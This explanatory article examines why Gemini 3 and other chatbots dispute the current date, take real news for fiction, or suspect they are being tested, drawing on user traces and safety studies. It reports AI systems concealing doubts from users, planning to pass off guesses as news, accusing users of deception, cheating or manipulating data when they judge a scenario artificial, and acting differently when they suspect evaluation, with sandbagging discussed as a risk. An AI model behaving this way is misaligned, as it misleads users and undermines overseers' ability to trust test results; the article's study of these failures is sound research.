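Gemini 3 also gave detailed reasons for calling real thumbnails and Wikipedia entries fake. No published study seems to have tested models for this exact behaviour, but research on related questions suggests how it could arise.

A model writes one word after another, each based on the text so far. Once it has written that a picture is AI-generated, the most natural way to continue is to list telltale details. Many such lists on the web mention garbled lettering, odd shadows or misshapen hands, and a model can write similar text about any image. On this account, Gemini 3 described giveaways because it had already called the pictures fake, and small, blurry thumbnails would have been especially easy to find fault with.

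Other experiments confirm that a model's stated reasons are a poor guide to how it reached its answer. Luo and colleagues cite studies in which models left the information that had decided their answer out of their reasoning. In their own experiments, Gemini 3.5 Flash often noted in its reasoning that a document conflicted with what it knew, but left this out of its explanation to the user. Claude Sonnet 5, by contrast, mentioned conflicts far more often in its explanation than in its reasoning.

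The Claude result is closer to what Gemini 3 may have done, since the objection appears mainly in the text meant for the reader. This does not prove that Claude invented its objections, which were correct because the documents were false. The recorded reasoning may also have been brief or incomplete.

Luo and colleagues also gave the models documents based on the correct answers, with no deliberate errors. The models still occasionally reported a conflict. The researchers suspect that some of these conflicts were real, because the language model that wrote the documents had made mistakes. In other cases, a model rated a document as fully plausible when asked to evaluate it, but reported a conflict when asked to use it in a task.

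The giveaways Gemini 3 listed could also have made it harder to persuade, because they stayed in the conversation and the model read them again before each new reply. Gemma became more confident after seeing a single letter it had chosen earlier, so a list of specific, technical-sounding flaws may have had a larger effect on Gemini 3.

Researchers could edit the picture to test whether the giveaways were the real reason for the verdict. If the model says that a distorted logo proves a thumbnail is fake, they can crop out the logo and show the model the cropped picture in a new conversation. If the model relied on the logo, it should now be less sure. If it is just as certain and points to a different flaw, the logo was not the reason.

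## When Gemini 3 takes the present for fiction or a test

In Karpathy's conversation, the argument ended once Gemini 3 used the search tool. Other users have described a different problem, which appears even when the model has the correct date in its prompt and search is on. In its reasoning trace, Gemini 3 treats the present as a story, a forecast or a test, but it then gives a normal answer, so users who don't open the trace see no sign of the problem.

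### What users found in the traces

The blogger Jeff Kaufman gives the fullest set of examples in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, published on 12 February 2026. Kaufman uses several models at work and thought Gemini 3 Pro could be much smarter than the others, but found that strange errors often held it back. The error he saw most often was trouble accepting changes in the world since its training.

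He first asked who leads the Department of War, the name President Trump revived for the Department of Defense in September 2025. The model correctly named Pete Hegseth. But in the trace, it wrote that its search results were "throwing up red flags" because they dated from 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term with JD Vance as vice president. This suggested "alternate reality or satire" to the model.

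Trump and Vance won their election in November 2024, two months before the model's cutoff. The model therefore doubted something its training data should have covered. This fits the evidence that models learn little about the last months before their cutoffs.

When Kaufman asked which language models were at the frontier, Gemini 3 described GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 in its trace as "speculative" and the search results about them as "fictional projections". Kaufman was using GPT-5.2 at work. When he asked about the vice president hosting an episode of *The Charlie Kirk Show*, the model called the search results "almost certainly simulated" but planned to present them as "current reality", with a disclaimer only if necessary.

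His request for the most surprising events of 2026 so far produced the most confusion. The model considered that the system clock might be wrong, that the user might want predictions, or that it might be "a future model with future data". In the end it assumed the user wanted a "future forecast" written as "current news".

Similar reports appeared in the week of the model's release. Alice Blair asked Gemini 3 to edit her newsletter about recent events in AI, and her prompt gave the correct date. The model wrote in its reasoning that it must treat the text as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date", and it did not believe that GPT-5 was a real model. It returned its edits without mentioning any of this. Another user reported that the model doubted the date in a substantial fraction of his coding sessions in Cursor.

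Blair also asked the model how likely it was that its situation was artificial. It often put the chance that it was in a simulated environment above 99%. During a casual coding task that needed no search, it put the chance that it was being evaluated between 10% and 65%. She reported that it often searched the web to check whether it was in a simulation, and that the results often made it more confident that it was. This is worse than the simulation case in the worked example above, where searching only stopped helping.

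The suspicion of being tested can also arise when no dates are involved. In December 2025, Willison quoted a trace in which a Gemini model (version not stated), reading another model's comments on its code, wrote, "If the user is testing me, I need to crush this."

People published these examples because they were odd, so they can't show how often the problem occurs. Kaufman picked questions he expected to cause trouble, but the first one he tried did so immediately, which suggests that such traces were not very rare. The users saw Google's summaries of the reasoning, which can make a passing doubt sound like a firm conclusion.

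Kaufman's examples show that Gemini 3 can write as if it accepts the date while treating the date as part of a fiction in its reasoning trace. It may have done the same with Karpathy. After searching, it apologized and told him that he had been right about everything, but the public evidence doesn't include its reasoning at that point.

### What Google recorded before release

Google had already found a number of cases in which Gemini 3 Pro clearly recognised that it was a language model in a synthetic environment. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or evading human oversight. Staff found these cases when they read records of some of the tests to look for evaluation awareness, which is a model's belief, right or wrong, that someone is testing it.

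In one test, the model had to solve problems with a faulty calculator. It considered fixing the calculator, then reasoned that "usually in these environments" a model should stick to the tool provided, because a later check might depend on the tool's strange results.

Another test was set at six in the morning on 22 November 2024. The model sent an email, then found that the email's timestamp was two hours later than the stated time. It wrote that this "might be a simulation artifact" and continued without mentioning the discrepancy. In the passage Google DeepMind quotes, the model doesn't question the outdated year, although it treated the correct year in Kaufman's prompt as suspicious.

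Google DeepMind also looked briefly at output from post-training. When a task seemed contradictory or impossible, the model sometimes expressed frustration in "overly emotional ways", and occasionally also the thought that its environment might be unrealistic. One trace contained the sentence "My trust in reality is fading" and an emoticon of a figure flipping a table. In another, the model suspected that a long conversation was only a test of whether it remembered the first instruction.

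The staff were particularly concerned about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, for instance to avoid looking dangerous. They found no examples, but warned that a model's awareness of oversight during training might make sandbagging more likely.

The model's suspicions in the safety tests were correct, because those environments were artificial. Google DeepMind gives no example of the model mistaking real use for a test, which is the error Kaufman and Blair described. Tests of this kind would probably not reveal that error, because a model that suspected everything would be right in all of them.

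### Measurements of evaluation awareness

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) later measured how well newer models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions. They showed each record to a model and asked up to five questions, such as whether it seemed to come from a benchmark or from a product in use. The record's score was the share of "test" answers.

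The main measure is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation. A model that guesses gets 0.5, and one that separates the two perfectly gets 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 0.76, tied for the lowest of the 12 models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 0.87. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got the highest, 0.89. The 12 models did not include Gemini 3 Pro.

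A good result on this measure doesn't rule out the kind of suspicion Blair described. The measure depends only on the order of the scores, so a model could rate every real conversation as probably a test and still do well, as long as it rated the actual tests higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified the actual tests as tests at least 90% of the time on every question and benchmark the researchers break down. GPT-5.4's rate depended on the question and was sometimes below 5%.

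The rate of false alarms is more relevant to Gemini 3's problem. In a separate experiment by Li and colleagues, six models judged real coding sessions and, on average, called them tests about half the time. All six judges found a Gemini model's sessions more test-like than those of Claude Opus 4.5, mainly because of how the models doing the work wrote. But the questions mention the possibility of a test, which may prompt a suspicion the judge would not otherwise have had.

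The benchmark therefore measures what a model can do when asked, which may have little to do with what it does unasked, the problem in Kaufman's traces. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several measures of evaluation awareness across 37 open models. Only one of the 15 pairs of measures had a statistically significant correlation.

*Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) reports low rates of evaluation awareness in Gemini models given coding tasks in Google's own alignment research code, with opportunities to misbehave. When the models did show such awareness, it usually came from prompts that encouraged them to think about their situation or pursue goals. These tasks may contain little recent news, so the result is compatible with frequent doubts about current events.

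### Where the suspicion might come from

Blair thinks Gemini 3 does this because Google used too much reinforcement learning on test-like tasks. A model that learned during this stage to treat every input as a graded exercise would usually have been right. Blair speculates that the habit also raised Gemini 3's test scores, so nobody at Google DeepMind had a reason to remove it. The faulty-calculator trace fits Blair's explanation, because "usually in these environments" sounds like something the model learned from earlier exercises.

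The best evidence that reinforcement learning can have this effect comes from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. In March 2026, Bronson Schoen of the safety group Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI reported on a period of reinforcement learning that was meant to improve o3's abilities and came before any safety training. During this period, the share of answers on safety tests in which o3's reasoning mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of the training exercises were safety tests. Reasoning about graders and oversight in general also became more common, even in a test where o3's reasoning stayed about the same length.

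In ordinary ChatGPT traffic, however, OpenAI confirmed this kind of reasoning in only about 0.03% of sampled replies. The o3 results make Blair's explanation more believable, but they don't explain why Gemini 3 would become suspicious when someone asks who runs a government department.

Google could test Blair's explanation by putting Kaufman's questions to copies of Gemini 3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning. If it is right, the early copies should mostly accept their search results, and the later ones should increasingly call them simulated. The later copies should also be more suspicious in tasks unrelated to dates.

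A reader of Kaufman's post wondered whether Google's defences against prompt injection were the cause. Attackers often tell a model something strange about its situation, so a model trained to resist them might learn to distrust anything strange. Google DeepMind lists several defences for Gemini 3 Pro, but some of them, such as removing suspicious links and asking the user for confirmation, operate outside the model and could not have changed how it reasons about news.

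This explanation also fits the traces less well. The model doubted the date in its prompt, which is not where attackers usually hide instructions, and the news reports it called fictional were not telling it to do anything. To confirm the explanation, Google would need to give the same search results to versions of the model trained with and without the defences. If the explanation is right, the version with the defences should be more suspicious of web pages, and much less so of a date in the system prompt.

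Kaufman's impression was that Gemini's "base state" is to be convinced that it is 2024. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that stating a date often doesn't change the year implied by a model's grammar, so this state could persist even when the prompt gives the right date. A model in that state could reconcile the two years by treating the present as hypothetical. In the trace about the events of 2026, the model wrote that the key was "to frame the date as the present", which is close to what this explanation predicts.

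If the doubts arise because training left Gemini 3 with an outdated sense of the current date, they should be rare in questions about 2023 and increasingly common in questions about later events. They should also mostly disappear if Google continues pre-training the model on text from 2025 and 2026 and changes nothing else.

Gemini 3's old training cutoff explains why the present looks wrong to it, but not why it so readily concludes that someone is testing it, when it could have concluded that its training data was out of date. A comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has the same cutoff, would help. If that model rarely reaches the same conclusion under the same prompts, something Google changed for Gemini 3 must have contributed.

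The most likely explanation is that Gemini 3's training leads it to assume an earlier date, which makes recent news look impossible, and that reinforcement learning on many artificial exercises has made "this is a test" the first explanation it considers. Nobody appears to have published the experiments that would confirm this.

### What the suspicion costs

The most obvious problem is wasted reasoning. Kaufman found that Gemini 3 Pro nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but only after spending "a lot of time and tokens" on imagined scenarios. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes, and generating more of them makes the user wait longer. Neither Kaufman nor Google has published figures for how much of this reasoning is unnecessary.

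During reinforcement learning, Google DeepMind penalised Gemini 3 Pro for long reasoning to make it more efficient. The long detours persisted, perhaps because the training exercises rarely mentioned events after the cutoff, so the detours were rarely penalised. The detours may also have helped in exercises that really did contain a trick.

The suspicion can also affect the answer. When Kaufman asked about the events of 2026, the model planned to "search and extrapolate", then write the result as news. If it had fully followed that plan, it could have mixed real events with guesses, and the reader would have had no way to tell them apart. With Blair's newsletter, the risk was that Gemini 3 would treat the text as fiction and check it for consistency rather than truth. It might then have left a wrong benchmark score uncorrected because every score for GPT-5 seemed imaginary.

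In both cases, the model did not mention its doubts in the reply. If it had told Blair that it did not recognise GPT-5, she could have corrected it or given it a source. Karpathy's conversation was more irritating, but he knew what the model was disputing.

Safety tests also become harder to interpret. Developers put models in invented scenarios to learn how they would behave in real ones. If a model's reasoning includes remarks that a scenario is fake, developers can't be sure that it would do the same when the consequences are real. Normally they could treat such remarks as a warning that the scenario is unrealistic, but the warning is less useful when the model makes the same remarks about genuine news.

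### Whether a suspicious model behaves better

Some models seem to behave better when they think they are being watched, as people often do, so constant suspicion might have an advantage. Readers of Kaufman's post joked that the way to make AI safe was to keep the world so strange that a model always thinks it is in a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested, and decreased when they added it.

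The joke contains a serious argument. Evaluation awareness makes test results misleading because the model may behave worse when it thinks it isn't being tested. If it always thinks it is being tested, it should behave the same way in tests and in real use.

But a model's behavior also depends on the kind of artificial situation it thinks it is in. In 2026, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team examined Gemini 3.1 Pro in three sets of scenarios. The first set has 40 work tasks that conflict with ethics, such as completing patient records before an audit when some data is missing. In the second, the model can cheat at a number-guessing game by opening the file that contains the answer. In the third, it plays an AI system that can avoid deletion only by blackmailing an executive.

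A second model read Gemini's full reasoning, not a summary, and judged whether it had treated the scenario as artificial. Gemini behaved unethically almost as often in those cases as it did overall. The rate depended on what it took the scenario to be:

| Gemini's interpretation | Unethical actions | Example from its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| A trap | Fewer than average | "This is a honeypot instruction." |
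| A safety test | Fewer than average | "This is a classic AI ethics test" |
| A puzzle or test of ability | More than average | "a classic puzzle setup" |
| A simulation or role-play | More than average | "I can just invent plausible dates since this is a simulation" |

Recognising a safety test did not always stop Gemini from misbehaving. After writing the sentence in the table about an ethics test, it manipulated the data, calling the task "an incredibly clever puzzle".

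The team chose these scenarios because Gemini's behaviour in them was striking, and the researchers had relatively few examples of traps and simulations. They also point out that the results don't prove that the interpretation caused the behaviour. Gemini might have settled on an action first and then described the situation in a way that justified it. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reliably avoided unethical actions in the same scenarios, so not all models show this pattern.

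These results considerably weaken the case for suspicion. In Kaufman's traces, the model called the present a simulation, a fictional setting or a request for predictions at least as often as it called it a test. A model that takes real events for a simulation may conclude that its actions have no consequences, rather than that someone is watching.

The suspicion also varies, but the argument requires it to be constant. Blair got estimates as low as 10%, and Krakovna and colleagues found little suspicion in realistic coding work. Newer models are better at telling tests from real use when asked. A model that behaves well only because it expects a grader could therefore behave worse in the situations that look most real.

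A developer can try to get consistent behaviour without relying on a false belief. *Eval Cooperativeness Mitigates Evaluation Gaming in LLMs*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes training models to help evaluators form accurate beliefs about how they behave in real use. A model trained this way may recognise a test but should still act as it would outside one. The researchers fine-tuned models on invented documents about this kind of cooperation, and in several cases closed 70% to 100% of the gap between behaviour in tests and in real use. The method addresses how a model acts when it suspects a test, so it would not by itself stop Gemini 3 from taking a news report for fiction.

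## Whether other models make the same mistake

Chatbots argued with users about the year long before Gemini 3, and models from several companies have done so since. Some had a search tool, some eventually conceded, and a few accused the user of bad faith.

### Bing in February 2023

In February 2023, Microsoft began letting people on a waiting list use a new Bing chatbot, a language model connected to its search engine. A Reddit user called Curious_Evolver asked it where the film *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing. In *Bing*, Willison (2023) quotes much of the conversation. Bing replied that the film would come out on 16 December 2022 and so wasn't showing yet. When the user asked for the date, it correctly gave 12 February 2023. According to Fortune (2023), it also claimed that this date was before December 2022.

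When the user pointed out the contradiction, Bing changed its stated date to 12 February 2022 instead of dropping its claim about the film, and never changed it back. When the user said their phone showed 2023, Bing suggested the phone had the wrong settings or a virus. It accused the user of trying "to deceive me, confuse me, and annoy me", and threatened to end the conversation unless the user apologised, changed the subject or started again "with a better attitude".

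So Bing started with the right date, then changed it to stay consistent with its original mistake, an outdated claim about a film. In a prompt that users extracted from the chatbot, Microsoft put the model's knowledge cutoff at some point in 2021, before the film came out.

Under the same prompt, Bing was supposed to search whenever the results might help, but the messages Willison quotes show no search during the argument. Even a search might not have settled it, because many web pages from before the release still describe the film as upcoming.

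Business Today (2023) warned that the screenshots could be fake. Willison thought they were probably genuine because they resembled other strange conversations with Bing. Jon Uleis, who had shared the conversation on Twitter, later reported a fix and posted a screenshot of an apology from the chatbot. Business Today reported this by 14 February. Microsoft probably changed the prompt or the surrounding software, because two days is very little time to retrain a model.

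Willison guessed that the hostile tone came from Microsoft relying on written instructions, where OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on human ratings of its answers.

### Google's earlier models

Gemini 2.5 has the same January 2025 cutoff as Gemini 3, and users were complaining about the same mistake seven months before Karpathy did. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), a thread on Google's developer forum, a user describes working with the model on a script whose output contained dates from 2025. In its reasoning, the model called these dates "far in the future" and attributed them to a wrong clock on the user's machine.

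The user asked the model for the date. The model immediately apologised, but only for the word "far", on the grounds that April 2025 was just a year away. When the user told it that the date was 3 April 2025, it replied that its internal clock showed 3 April 2024.

The user also posted the model's reasoning at this point, which is missing from the public record of Karpathy's conversation. The reasoning listed four possible explanations: the user had made a typo, which it rated most likely; the user sincerely believed it was 2025; this was a test; or the user's clock was wrong. It did not mention that the model's own information might be out of date. The model made the same mistake as Gemini 3 but was more polite, as its reasoning included a plan to suggest a mix-up "without being accusatory".

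Another user in the thread showed the model a picture from a security camera, and it objected to the year. The user then pretended to be from the future, which the model eventually accepted. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Feedback*, the model decided after several days of conversation that its user was a time traveller. Business Today mentions that Bing gave a user the same explanation. A model that assumes time travel can keep its own date and still trust the user. The models may also have been playing along with what looked like a game.

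Most of these users had no search tool on. Replies in the thread explain that Google AI Studio provides no tools by default.

A model could still make the mistake when it had the current date. *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues* (Karl_Ernst, 2025) reproduces the model's comments on a long document. The comments gave the current date as 3 April 2025, then objected that the document described events from January to March 2025 as if they had already happened. They questioned whether the text was a "scenario analysis" set in the near future and recommended rewriting those events as possibilities. This would be expected if the stated date had changed the model's declarative year but not its associative year, the two separate notions that van Adrichem and colleagues found in smaller models.

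Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, also got the year wrong in May 2025. People who asked whether it was 2025 got the answer that it was 2024. Android Authority (2025) reported the error on 28 May and added two days later that Google had fixed it.

In September 2025, Willison asked Nano Banana, Google's image model, for key world events of December 2024, and it answered that the date was in the future. Google's documentation gave the model's cutoff as June 2025, according to Willison's post, which van Adrichem and colleagues quote in their references. This mistake is stranger than Gemini 3's because the rejected date was six months before the model's documented cutoff, not after it. The documented cutoff may have been wrong, or the model may have had little text from its last months of data.

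### Denials of recent events

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. That morning, *Wired* asked four AI services why this had happened. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes the wrong answers. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen," and suggested that the user had confused real events with misleading accounts online. Perplexity, an AI search service, found no "credible reporting" of the capture and blamed misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* (Marcus, 2026) reports that Claude and Google's chatbot did better.

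ChatGPT and Perplexity could both use information from beyond their training data. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, repeated the question on 5 January. This time ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. The centre concluded that the automated decision about when to search was at fault, and called this a product defect.

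The repeat test is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChatGPT's decision to search on 5 January may have come from a patch. Marcus found its answer corrected within hours of Wired's test and suspected that OpenAI had patched it. But a poor decision about whether to search would still explain the original denial.

Perplexity's spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". CJR takes this to mean that the service used less computing power on the answer. If so, suspicion of the user helped cause the outdated answer, whereas in Karpathy's conversation the outdated belief probably caused the suspicion.

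Lack of search explains why a model doesn't know about an event, but not why it denies the event. ChatGPT could have replied that it had no information about a capture instead of denying it. Gemini 3 Pro and many other models also tended to guess on the AA-Omniscience benchmark instead of admitting they didn't know.

Wired's questions also didn't test whether ChatGPT would back down. Howling Infinite's *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* describes a longer dispute on 22 April 2026, in which ChatGPT insisted that Eric Adams was the mayor of New York. The writer gave it the date and explained that Zohran Mamdani had taken office on 1 January, but ChatGPT again said the writer was wrong.

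ChatGPT can stick to a wrong answer just as firmly when dates are not involved. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a viral video from September in which ChatGPT miscounts the letter *e* in a word and then defends its answer.

### The wrong year with the right date in the prompt

The coding tool Cursor tells its models the date at the start of a conversation. In *Today is the Wrong Year* (2026), a thread on Cursor's forum, a user asked Composer 1.5, Cursor's own model, for the date, and it answered Monday, 9 February 2025. 9 February was a Sunday in 2025 and a Monday in 2026.

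Cursor's staff first replied that the prompt contained the wrong year. After changes to the prompt had mixed results, they described the error as "quite baked into the model itself". A reply to a similar report in June, *Incorrect year in agent system context (user_info)* (2026), stated more firmly that the prompt gave 2026 and the model sometimes answered with the year from its training. The model seems to have copied the rest of the date correctly, including the weekday, which supports this explanation. One user noticed the problem when the tool created a licence file dated 2025.

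Nobody had argued with these models or shown them anything suspicious, so distrust of the user can't explain the error. They used the year they had learned in training instead of the one in the prompt.

*Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027* (Landymore, 2026) reports a milder version of the mistake. In January 2026, Landymore asked several systems whether 2027 was next year. AI Overviews said no, and explained that next year was 2028 and the year after that was 2027. ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also began with "No", but corrected themselves within the same reply. Claude gave the correct date before correcting itself. Gemini 3 answered correctly.

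The first "No" probably came from training text, nearly all of which was written in years when 2027 was not next year. ChatGPT and Claude then withdrew that answer when it conflicted with the date. Three years earlier, Bing had resolved the same kind of conflict by changing the date instead of its answer.

### How things stand in late 2026

No systematic comparison shows which current models accept the date from a user and which dispute it. In the closest study, Pęzik and colleagues measured how often models decline questions about events after their knowledge ends. The rates ranged from 13% for Gemma 3 4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google made both models, so knowing the developer does little to predict how a model will behave. But declining a question is different from denying an event, and the researchers did not argue with the models.

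*AI Roundtable Debate*, published by the AI company Opper, reports a single run in which four models debated what year it was. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast chose 2024, Claude Opus 4.6 chose 2025, and GPT-5 correctly chose 2026. Gemini dismissed GPT-5's answer as a "bald assertion" and saw no sign that 2025 had arrived. GPT-5 referred to the date "in this environment", so it may have been given a date that the others lacked, which would make the comparison unfair.

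Claude gave the best argument but still answered incorrectly. It reasoned that the year must be later than 2024 because models such as itself and GPT-5 existed, but then rejected 2026 as "premature". Temso (2026), a list of model cutoffs, puts the end of Claude's training data in August 2025, so Claude apparently still treated the end of its data as the present.

Users of Google's developer products continued to report the problem in 2026. In *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future :-)*, raoul (2026) describes showing a model a picture of a log dated 2026. The model treated the date as a bug, tried to fix it, and would not accept an explanation. *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* describes a model in Google's coding tool Antigravity that took the current year for the future and gave the user invented web links, although the Gemini app gave the same user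 working ones. Neither user names the exact version, so these reports can't show whether Google has improved the model itself.

Nobody appears to have published a similar report about Gemini 4. That is weak evidence that Google fixed the problem, since it made Gemini 4 Argon generally available only in October 2026. It is unknown how Gemini 3.5 and 3.6, or the current Claude and GPT models, would respond to Karpathy's articles with search off.

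Recent training cutoffs may be hiding the problem. Temso gives June 2026 as the cutoff for the four Claude models that Anthropic listed as current in October. If one of these models mistakes the end of its training data for the present, it will give the year as 2026, which will be correct until the end of December. January 2027 will be a better test, because several of the reports above date from January and February, just after the year changed.

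A model can also accept the current year but give facts from an earlier one. Search Engine World's *AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones* (2026) describes a mid-2026 test in which Alibaba's Qwen, answering in German, named the iPhone 16 as Apple's current model "as of July 2026", ten months after the iPhone 17 came out. Mistral's model gave the 2026 price of Germany's national transit pass as €49, the 2024 price. These errors are harder to notice than a refusal to believe the date, because the answers look up to date.

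### General habits and Gemini's own

The main cases in which a model disputed a date or a recent event compare as follows.

| Model | What the user provided | Search | Did it give way? | Treatment of the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3, November 2025 | The year, articles and images | Off, then on | Yes, after searching | Accused him of trickery and forgery |
| Bing, February 2023 | The year, as shown on a phone | Available | No | Accused the user of deception |
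| Gemini 2.5, April 2025 | The date | Apparently off | No | Suggested a mix-up or a wrong clock |
| Nano Banana, September 2025 | A question about December 2024 | Not reported | Not tested | No accusation reported |
| ChatGPT, January 2026 | A question about Maduro's capture | Available, apparently unused | Not tested | Suggested confusion |
| Perplexity, January 2026 | The same question | Built in | Not tested | Blamed misinformation |
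| ChatGPT, April 2026 | The date and the mayor's name | Not reported | Not when first corrected | Told the writer they were wrong |

Placing the present too early is a general problem. Models from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI and Cursor have all done it or denied events that had already happened by the actual date. Models also commonly explain away evidence of the date, and readily attribute it to errors in a phone, a clock or the news before allowing that their own information may be out of date.

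Models differ more in how readily they resist the date they are given. Zahran and colleagues found that strange dates in the system prompt reduced the accuracy of two Llama models. In the cases where accuracy fell most, the models refused or questioned the date in 11% to 52% of their answers. The other models tested showed no significant loss of accuracy, although the study's prompts also gave a cutoff next to the date. Training must therefore affect how readily a model objects.

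Accusing the user of deliberate deception is rarer, but Bing did it nearly three years before Gemini 3. Only Gemini 3 is known to have called genuine pictures AI-generated and listed the supposed signs. This may be due more to the test than to the model, because hardly anyone else in these cases showed a model a series of pictures and articles.

The belief that the present is fiction or a test is the trait most likely to be specific to Gemini. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, the model still holds this belief while reading search results, and none of the cases from other companies includes anything similar. The tendency may have begun before Gemini 3, since Gemini 2.5 had already treated Karl_Ernst's document as a possible scenario and considered that a user might be testing it. Other companies' models could also have the same doubts and still answer politely and correctly, and users would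 rarely know because they rarely see those models' full reasoning.
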